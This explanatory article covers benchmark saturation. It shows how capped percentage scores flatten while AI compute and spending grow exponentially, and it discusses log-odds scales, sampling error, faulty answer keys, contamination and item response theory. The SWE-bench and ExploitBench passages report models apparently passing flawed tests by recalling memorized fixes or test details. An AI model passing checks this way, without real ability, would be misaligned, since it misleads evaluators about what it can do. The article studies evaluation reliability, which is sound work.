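# Saturating benchmarks: why AI capability can look linear while compute and cost grow exponentially

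## Scores that stop at 100 percent and costs that do not

Researchers usually report an AI model's ability as the percentage of a set of tasks it gets right, and they report what the model took to build and run in arithmetic operations or dollars. The score cannot go above 100 percent, but operations and dollars have no such limit, and for several years the leading developers have multiplied both every year. A plot of scores against operations or dollars therefore almost has to flatten eventually, and it is hard to tell how much of the flattening comes from slower progress in AI and how much from the limit on the score.

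*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That is about ninety times its quarterly average for 2023. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix, cannot exceed 100 percent. A table from R&D World (2026) has Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solving 88.6 percent of the problems and its stronger Mythos 5 solving 95.5 percent. A successor to Mythos 5 can therefore add at most 4.5 points, however much it costs.

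### Benchmarks, compute and cost

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs to fix in a program or facts to find on the web, and the score is nearly always the percentage a model gets right. Because the set is fixed, people can use it to compare models from different years, but it does not get harder as models improve. Once the best models all score near the top, their scores no longer distinguish them, which is called saturation.

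In AI, "compute" means computation as a resource, and it comes in two kinds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, and the developer pays for it once. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time someone runs it, so its cost recurs with every task. That cost is higher for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

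Cost is what someone pays for either kind of compute, and the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Better hardware accounts for most of the gap. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year. For a single buyer, compute can also become more expensive. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones for comparable compute. Some of that quarter's increase therefore probably came from higher prices rather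 than more computing.

A company's compute bill covers much more than training one model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two uses. Even the research half goes largely to experiments, and final training runs used only a minor part of it in 2024. Comparing $10 billion with 95.5 percent is therefore a fair way to show that scores have a ceiling while spending does not, but a bad way to work out what a percentage point costs.

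### How fast the spending grows

Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The electrical power of the computers it uses rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected 2026 capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the cloud companies, which own most of the machines. It also reported that the price of a unit of compute was falling fast. Total spending still rose because usage grew faster than the price fell.

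Fivefold growth a year since 2020 compounds to roughly 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's margin of error on the yearly rate runs from four to six times, and compounding widens that range. Over six years, growth of four times a year gives a factor of about 4,100, while six times a year gives about 46,700.

In practice, the money available limits spending. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, points out that the recent pace requires exponentially increasing amounts of capital, and that the largest labs now plan projects that cost far more than their current profits. Anthropic alone expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. If lenders stop lending, the cost curve will stop rising because spending itself has stopped rising, whereas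 a benchmark score stops at 100 percent even if the model keeps improving.

### Four kinds of growth, and what a logarithmic axis does to them

"Linear" and "exponential" have exact meanings, but people use them loosely in arguments about AI, which causes a good deal of confusion. Let *x* be an input, such as compute in some convenient unit, and *y* the output. In the table, each column has four times the input of the one before.

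| Growth | Formula | *x* = 1 | *x* = 4 | *x* = 16 | *x* = 64 | Straight line on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *y* = *x* | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | ordinary axes |
| Logarithmic | *y* = 1 + log₂ *x* | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | logarithmic *x*-axis |
| Power law | *y* = √*x* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | both axes logarithmic |
| Exponential | *y* = 2ˣ | 2 | 16 | 65,536 | about 18 quintillion | logarithmic *y*-axis |

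Quadrupling the input quadruples a linear output, adds 2 to a base-2 logarithmic output regardless of its size, and doubles a square-root output. The square root is one case of a power law, a formula in which the output is proportional to the input *x* raised to a fixed exponent. Each extra unit of input adds less than the last if the exponent is below 1, and more if it is above 1.

The square root and the logarithm both have diminishing returns, but the logarithm's diminish much faster. Doubling a square root always requires multiplying the input by four. Doubling a base-2 logarithm from 7 to 14 requires multiplying the input by 128, and doubling it again to 28 requires multiplying the new input by 16,384.

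Capability can look linear while compute grows exponentially. The simplest case is a score that rises with the logarithm of compute, so that steady gains require exponential growth in compute. Suppose a score rises by ten points for every fivefold increase in compute, and compute rises fivefold every year. The score then rises by ten points every year, but each gain takes five times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI's capability index, a fitted scale with no ceiling, has a similar pattern. Its frontier has advanced by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, though better algorithms contributed as well as more compute.

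Equal distances represent equal differences on an ordinary axis but equal ratios on a logarithmic one, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The effect on a chart depends on which axis is logarithmic.

A logarithmic vertical axis makes steady exponential growth look like a straight line. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) uses one to chart the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, then $6.5 billion, then $30 billion, then $105 billion by August 2026. On an ordinary axis tall enough for the last figure, the first two would sit at 2 and 6 percent of its height, and revenue would seem to shoot up from almost nothing. On the logarithmic axis, the same figures rise in a nearly straight line, which can make a change in the growth rate easy to miss. In *Are the last 3 months the start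 of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) says a similar revenue line "looks pretty linear", but the yearly breakdown shows the growth rate rising, from 3.2 times to 4.7 times to an annualised 8 times.

The effect on the horizontal axis is close to the opposite. If scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent cost $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, the four points lie on a straight line when the cost axis is logarithmic. On a linear cost axis, the first three points fall in the leftmost tenth of the chart, and the line rises slowly from 60 to 80 percent across the rest. Both charts are correct, but a reader who skips the axis labels will get a different idea from each of what the next 20 points would cost.

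### The S-curve

None of the four kinds of growth has a top. Even the logarithm passes any number eventually. A percentage needs a curve with two ends, and the usual choice is the logistic function, whose graph is an S lying on its side:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *p* is the success rate, and *z* can be any number, positive or negative. Solving for *z* gives *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Statisticians call this the log-odds. A model that gets three tasks in four right has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. As the success rate approaches 100 percent, the log-odds rise without limit.

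The slope of the curve at a score of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50 percent, 0.16 at 80, 0.05 at 95 and 0.01 at 99. The same small improvement in log-odds therefore raises the score about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 99 percent.

The middle of the S-curve also looks straight. Between log-odds of −1 and +1, the score rises from 27 to 73 percent, while a straight line tangent to the curve at its midpoint rises from 25 to 75 percent. The two never differ by more than two percentage points in this range, and chance alone moves a mid-range score by about that much on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Someone who has watched a benchmark only over this stretch cannot tell an S-curve from a line that will keep rising.

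Low scores grow almost exponentially as log-odds rise. Log-odds of −5, −4, −3 and −2 correspond to scores of 0.7, 1.8, 4.7 and 12 percent, each more than double the one before. Steady progress in log-odds can look like acceleration at low scores, linear growth in the middle of the range and stagnation near 100 percent.

The last phase causes most of the trouble. Take an imaginary model that starts at 50 percent and whose log-odds rise by exactly 1 each year:

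| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Score (percent) | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Gain in points | – | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 500 | 269 | 119 | 47 | 18 | 7 |

In this example, the ratio of successes to failures is set to multiply by 2.7 every year, so improvement never slows by that measure. But the yearly gains in the score are 23, 15, 7, 3 and 1 percentage points, which would make AI progress look as if it were stalling.

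A model whose improvement really was slowing down could produce the same scores as in the example, and the scores alone can't show which happened. Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, which stretches the S-curve, and some have wrong answer keys, which put the highest attainable score below 100 percent. The assumption that log-odds rise steadily therefore needs to be tested on each benchmark.

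### Two readings of the same chart

Flat scores alongside soaring costs have two possible interpretations. One is that AI has steep diminishing returns to resources, and the chart shows them accurately. The philosopher Toby Ord takes roughly this view in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), though he allows that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures. The other is that returns are constant or even growing, and the percentage scale hides this. People who favor this interpretation often cite outputs without a ceiling, such as revenue. Todd prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest to game, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. But revenue also depends on how many customers have heard of the product, and not all the revenue data supports this interpretation. Anthropic's revenue per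 dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72 in the third quarter.

The two readings conflict only if they are about the same quantity. If the imaginary model's compute budget grows fivefold a year, from 1 unit in year 0 to 3,125 in year 5, the first year's increase of 4 units adds 23 points, while the last year's increase of 2,500 units adds about 1. The points gained per unit of added compute fall by a factor of nearly 13,000.

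The return measured in log-odds, which have no ceiling, still fell by a factor of 625, because one unit of log-odds took 4 units of compute at the start and 2,500 at the end. The ceiling on percentage scores accounts for the remaining factor of about 20. In this example, the first reading holds for log-odds per unit of compute, but the percentage scale makes the decline look much larger than it is.

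Suppose a customer needs a hundred such tasks done in a row without a mistake, and that mistakes are independent. In year 1, at 73 percent, the chance of that is practically zero. It is 16 percent in year 4 and 51 percent in year 5. Year 5 was the most expensive and added only one point to the score, but it raised this customer's chance of success by more than all the earlier years combined.

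## Checking whether a benchmark can still tell models apart

Flat scores are evidence of slower progress only if the benchmark could have shown faster progress, and many benchmarks soon can't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests designed to stay hard for years that models saturated within months. Anyone fitting a curve to a benchmark's scores should first check the spread among the top models, the sampling error, the answer keys, the guessing floor and contamination, in that order. The first two come first because checking them requires only a leaderboard and the number of questions.

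### Spread and sampling error

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores between 92.6 and 96.0 percent for six recent models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Such a narrow spread is usually the first sign that a benchmark is losing its ability to tell models apart, provided that the models were tested under the same conditions. Scores can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another that preserved its reasoning between requests. The choice of harness therefore determines whether the benchmark looks saturated or still has more than a third of its range left.

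The gaps between models must also be larger than chance would produce. A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. For a success rate *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about one percentage point for a score of 95 percent on 500 questions. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error, because both scores vary. By convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, which happens 5 percent of the time when two models are equally good.

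Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on 500 questions and the fifth best scores 92. The gap is 3 points, or 15 questions, and its standard error is 1.56 points. The gap is therefore 1.93 standard errors, just below the threshold of 1.96. With the same scores on 517 questions, it would reach the threshold.

Such near misses become more common toward the top of the scale. The S-curve is 25 times flatter at a score of 99 percent than at 50 percent, so the same improvement in log-odds raises the score 25 times less. The sampling error is only five times smaller, so detecting that improvement takes about 25 times as many questions.

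This calculation treats the two models' mistakes as unrelated, which can be too pessimistic. Both models answer the same questions, so anyone with the individual answers can compare them question by question. If the better model's 25 failures are all among the weaker model's 40, it wins on 15 questions and loses on none, which would almost never happen by luck. But a model's results vary from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on a set of 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight.

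### Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses

If 5 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95 percent. Two models that really solve 99 and 97 percent of the tasks score about 94 and 92 percent. The gap is still about two points, but the ratio between their failure rates changes. The better model really fails a third as often as the other, but appears on the leaderboard to fail about three-quarters as often.

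A published error rate may not describe the whole benchmark. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2 percent on MMLU Math to 42 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the chart behind these figures plots "Precision@50", the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that are invalid. For GSM8K, 21 of the 50 questions that a statistical method had singled out were invalid. The benchmark has more than a thousand questions, so 42 percent is not its overall error rate.

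If a model can answer a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it scores 0.25 + 0.75*k* on average, so guessing shrinks every gap between models by a quarter. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options, scores of 96.0 and 92.6 percent correspond to answering about 94.7 and 90.1 percent of the questions without guessing. Guessing matters more at the bottom of the scale, where a model that can answer 4 percent of the questions scores 28 percent. Analysts can build both the floor set by guessing and the ceiling into a log-odds scale, as the next section explains, but only if they know roughly where the two limits are.

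### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. It raises scores without a matching gain in ability, and it can raise some models' scores more than others, so it may also change how the models rank. It can also saturate a benchmark that would otherwise still have room for higher scores.

One way to look for contamination is to rebuild the test from material newer than the models' training data. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 percent. On a version built from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026, they scored 39.0 and 5.5 percent. The newer tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Still, a chart of the original scores would make the ability look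 complete, even though Astra has most of the range left to gain on the newer version.

### Saturation, stagnation and an index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores bunch together well below that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation. Stagnation may come from a weakness that current models share, a noisy test or flawed tasks, and a new kind of model may end it.

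In their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark as a case where stagnation ended that way. By September 2026, five models in OpenAI's table scored between 97.5 and 98.5 percent on it, so it has gone from stagnation to much closer to saturation.

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compute an index from the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of questions *n*:

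SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. Values from 0.01 to 0.3 count as "low" saturation, values from 0.7 as "high", and values from 0.9 as "very high".

The unusual part is √*n*, where the ordinary standard error has *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose it so that a few benchmarks with enormous test sets would not dominate the results. In effect, the formula treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22. For top and fifth scores of 95 and 92 percent on 500 questions, the choice decides the verdict:

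| | Default (√500 ≈ 22) | All 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.4 points | 1.56 points |
| *R* | 0.41 | 1.93 |
| Index | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Label | high | low |

The same leaderboard can be rated highly saturated or barely saturated, depending on how many questions the formula counts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, a difference of five questions. The benchmark's index is 0.92 by default, but about 0.14, or "low", with all 500 questions counted. Even a "low" rating doesn't mean that the test separates the models. Akhtar and colleagues use a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so benchmarks in nearly the whole "low" band fail to separate first place from fifth. *R*, the gap in standard errors, is a better guide than the label when it is computed with the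 full number of questions.

The formula also omits the definition's second condition, closeness to the ceiling. The top models on LiveBench, a regularly refreshed benchmark, score within 1.1 points of each other at about 79 percent, and LiveBench's index is 0.99, higher than MATH-500's. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, which readers could not have determined from the index alone.

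### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them taken from reports that AI developers published between 2022 and late 2025. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with very high saturation. The 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench, and the count depends on the square root. When every question was counted, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed nearly the same, but only 18.3 percent of them kept their saturation label. Counting more questions can only lower the index, so fewer than 29 would probably qualify. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore much weaker than the ranking.

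A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. That trend is modest and not statistically significant, but age remained one of the most consistent factors in a regression that included the other properties. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the index formula includes *n*, so a larger *n* lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. Using more questions is still good practical advice, because it makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models.

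Several features thought to protect against saturation had no detectable effect. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as those with a fixed set of options, in groups of 31 and 28 that were similar in age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks did saturate less than others of comparable age, though the first version of ARC-AGI, one of the examples, has since saturated.

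The result on private test sets deserves less confidence than the others. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. A sample this small could miss a large benefit from keeping questions secret.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

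Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, is made up of research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

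The test changed while scores were rising. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the corrected version, released on June 12, fixed twelve of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Scores from before and after June are therefore not strictly comparable. If a correct answer would have been marked wrong on all nineteen problems, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent was much closer to the maximum than it looked. But the errors can't account for much of the rise, because a score of 5 percent becomes only 8 percent when measured against a maximum of 62.

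Contamination is a reasonable worry here too, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what contamination would produce. The same comparison is unnecessary for GPT-6 Astra, because it solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4 (97.6 percent) and so missed at most one of those hidden from OpenAI.

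The next four scores in OpenAI's table are 87.8, 87.8, 83.0 and 73.2 percent. The default saturation index for this set is about 0.18, or "low", because the fifth model is so far behind. Tier 4 can still rank those older models, but it has only one problem left, worth 2.4 points, to measure any improvement on GPT-6 Astra. So a benchmark can be useless for tracking the frontier well before its saturation index is high.

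Mathematics has plenty of harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and requires models to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent with a budget of $300 per problem, although it is at the top of another mathematics scale.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems and kept 500. Models try to repair each fault from a description, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. By early 2026 progress seemed to be slowing, as the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 result "close to 100%", but that figure is a percentage of human performance. On February 23, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding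 capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Others had tests that were too broad, such as a task that described one fault but tested for three.

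If all 82 flawed problems were unsolvable, the maximum possible score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time. Progress may have slowed mostly because scores were nearing that artificial limit.

Models have since gone well past it. To score the 95.5 percent cited in the previous section, Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed problems. Memorization is one likely explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes that named the parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

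Stronger models may also be better at guessing what a badly written test checks for. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable this way. The score doesn't distinguish such guessing from other reasons for passing. Wrong tests held scores down, and contamination then pushed them up by an unknown amount, so SWE-bench Verified is a poor basis for judging either a slowdown in 2025 or the jump that followed.

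### What remains measurable

Average accuracy can approach its maximum while other aspects of performance still vary. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The researchers also measured how often a model answered all four variants in a family correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The top five averaged 85.8 percent on that measure.

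The stricter measure also separates the five models more widely. Their scores run from 80.5 to 92.4 percent, a gap of nearly three standard errors by the ordinary formula, while their single-try accuracies were within two points of each other. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster in certain task families, and 73 percent of all wrong answers were in visual perception tasks.

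Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so their results overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Individual human testers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 tries.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, went further with CORE-Bench Hard, which asks AI agents to rerun the code behind published research and recover its results. They list six things to study once accuracy has saturated:

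- flaws and shortcuts in the tasks
- performance on unfamiliar kinds of task
- efficiency
- reliability
- the separate contributions of the model and its scaffold (the program that lets it act as an agent)
- the help an agent gives to people

Strong agents got far enough to expose flaws in the benchmark that weaker agents had rarely reached. Their logs showed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts, such as an answer already in a file, in 20. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100 percent and several others scored 97.4 percent. With so few tasks, the 95 percent interval around 97.4 percent runs from 86.8 to 99.5 percent, so accuracy could not rank these agents. Cost could still separate some of them, since one agent scored 97.4 percent for about 60 percent less money than another with the same score.

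Scaffolds mattered even more. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 51.3 percent with another. The agents also underestimated their own success. In repeated runs they succeeded 93 percent of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1 percent.

Sometimes a benchmark saturates because models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard this as the desirable case, and CORE-Bench is a fairly good candidate for it. Scores stayed near the top after Nadgir and colleagues removed the errors and shortcuts. The leading agents also scored close to 100 percent on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields the original had not covered, such as physics and engineering. Nadgir and colleagues then had five people try to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Working alone took them 2.11 times as long, and five of the 25 solo attempts hit the three-hour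 limit, while none of the assisted attempts did. The size of the speedup is uncertain because the five participants also co-wrote the study, but in 19 of the 25 assisted attempts the agent did all the work after the initial setup.

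## Converting percentages to a scale without a ceiling

How much improvement a percentage point represents depends on the starting score. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves a model's failures, and so does going from 98 to 99 percent, a gain of only one point. The two improvements look much more alike when measured by the proportional change in the error rate (the share of tasks a model fails) or the odds (successes per failure), or by the change in the log-odds.

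| | From 90 to 95 percent | From 98 to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score | up 5 points | up 1 point |
| Error rate | 10 to 5 percent (halved) | 2 to 1 percent (halved) |
| Odds | 9 to 19 (times 2.1) | 49 to 99 (times 2.0) |
| Log-odds | 2.20 to 2.94 (up 0.75) | 3.89 to 4.60 (up 0.70) |

When failures are rare, the odds of success are close to 1 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the model started at 90 percent accuracy or 99.9 percent.

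The error rate is the easiest of the three to explain, and it is often all that someone correcting a good model's mistakes needs. It works badly for weak models, because a model that goes from 1 to 2 percent correct has doubled its successes, but its error rate has only fallen from 99 to 98 percent. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, so going from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.70, the same as going from 98 to 99 percent.

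Converting scores to log-odds removes the ceiling but adds no information, and it stretches the noise at the top of the scale along with the scores. For a score of *p* on *n* questions, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). On 500 questions, that is 0.09 for a score of 50 percent and 0.45 for a score of 99 percent. A model with five failures in 500 therefore has log-odds of 4.6, give or take 0.9 (two standard errors), and a model with no failures has infinite log-odds.

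### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

Plain log-odds assume that scores can run from 0 to 100 percent. If guessing earns a floor *f* and faulty answer keys impose a ceiling *c*, a model that has covered a share *p* of the range between them scores *s* = *f* + (*c* − *f*)*p*. Solving for *p* and taking its log-odds gives

*z* = ln((*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *s*))

With *f* = 0 and *c* = 1, this is the ordinary formula.

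Correcting for the guessing floor makes little difference for strong models. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25 percent, the scores of 96.0 and 92.6 percent are 0.65 apart in log-odds without the correction and 0.66 apart with it. For a weak model that scores 28 percent, the correction lowers the log-odds from −0.9 to −3.2.

The ceiling matters most for the best models, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. A score of 93 percent has log-odds of 2.6 if the ceiling is 100 percent and 3.8 if it is 95. Going from 93 to 94 adds 0.16 to the log-odds in the first case and 0.70 in the second, so a five-point error in the ceiling makes the same gain look more than four times as large.

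On SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent that looked like a slowdown is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the ceiling is 100 percent. If the flawed tasks lowered the ceiling to 83.6 percent, the gain is 1.25, and the slowdown may well disappear. But Mythos 5 later scored well above 83.6 percent, where the formula is undefined because *c* − *s* is negative. An analyst who corrects for a ceiling should therefore try several plausible values and report how much the result changes.

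### Item response theory

Even with the right floor and ceiling, one benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. Once the best models fail only a handful of tasks, their log-odds are mostly noise, and the benchmark gives little information about models too weak to solve any. A scale that spans several years has to combine easy benchmarks with hard ones, although few models have been tested on both.

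Educational testing has the same problem when students sit different exams, and its usual solution is item response theory. In a simple version, each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the log-odds of a correct answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. If some students take both exams, their answers can be used to place both exams on the same scale.

Suppose model A scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88 percent. On a hard benchmark, B scores 12 percent and model C scores 50 percent. If one unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds on both benchmarks, B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, though the two never took the same test. C would score about 98 percent on the easy benchmark, only ten points more than B, and A would score about 2 percent on the hard one.

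Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that averaging scores presupposes a theory of capability, just as estimating ability this way does. Averaging assumes that every question is equally informative and that mistakes are random noise around a true score. Some versions of item response theory let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if they fail different questions. These versions still assume that mistakes are random, an assumption that AI models often violate because rewording a question or changing the settings can shift their answers systematically. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case, and its estimated ability would depend heavily on which score an analyst entered.

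### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function, the S-curve that turns log-odds into a success rate. *C* is the capability of the AI model, and *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope α is the number of units of log-odds that one unit of capability adds on that benchmark, as the formula's other form makes plain: ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(*C* − *D*).

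Benchmarks need different slopes because some mix tasks of very different difficulty. For example, a benchmark might have half its tasks at difficulty −3 and half at +3, with one unit of ability adding 1 to the log-odds of success on each task. A model of ability 0 would score 50 percent and a model of ability 1 would score 55 percent, so the log-odds of the overall score would rise by only 0.2. The rise is small because the benchmark has no tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the extra ability would improve the success rate most.

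Ho and colleagues took their scores from Epoch AI's database, which combines Epoch's own tests with results from elsewhere. After dropping models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the scores a complete table would have. They then used least squares to fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores plus a mild penalty on extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

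The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each *C* − *D*, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the origin and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate.

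One unit of capability is therefore the improvement that adds 1 to a model's log-odds on WinoGrande. These are some of the resulting estimates, with the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 at their high settings:

| Model | Release | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
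| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

Differences between capability scores are more informative than ratios. GPT-5's 2.65 is 66 percent higher than GPT-4's 1.60, but a different zero point would change that percentage. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between the two. The formula predicts that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raises a WinoGrande score from 83 to 93 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty equal to GPT-5's capability, the same step would raise the score from 1.5 to 50 percent.

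### The trend of 0.55 units a year

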